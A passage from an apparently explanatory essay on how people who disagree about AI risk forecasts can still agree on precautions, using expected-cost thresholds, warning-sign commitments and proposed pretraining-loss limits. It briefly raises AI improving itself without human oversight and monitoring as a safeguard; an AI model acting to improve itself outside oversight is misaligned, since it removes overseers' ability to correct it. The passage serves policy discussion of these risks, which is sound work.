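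Williams finds none of the sceptics' arguments decisive, and notes that the best of them are compatible with AI increasingly doing AI research, becoming more capable than people at many tasks and changing the world. Responsible sceptics must therefore accept that the believers could be right, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

### Agreeing on precautions without agreeing on the forecast

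People who disagree about a forecast can often still agree on what to do. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 2%, so someone who estimates 5% and someone who estimates 60% should both support it. If the precaution costs $20 billion, the threshold rises to 40%, and only the second person should support it. Agreement should therefore be easier to reach on cheap measures, such as better monitoring, than on expensive ones, such as a long pause in training.

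One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

People can also agree in advance on what to do if a specific warning sign appears. Someone who expects a plateau should find this promise easy to make, because they don't expect to have to act on it. Pachocki's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss works this way, since a company would have to stop only if it reached a limit.

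The choice of warning sign still matters. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limits on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan nevertheless wants to work with other companies on shared measures, and says that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which number to watch, but leading scientists at both support slowing down when the warning signs appear.
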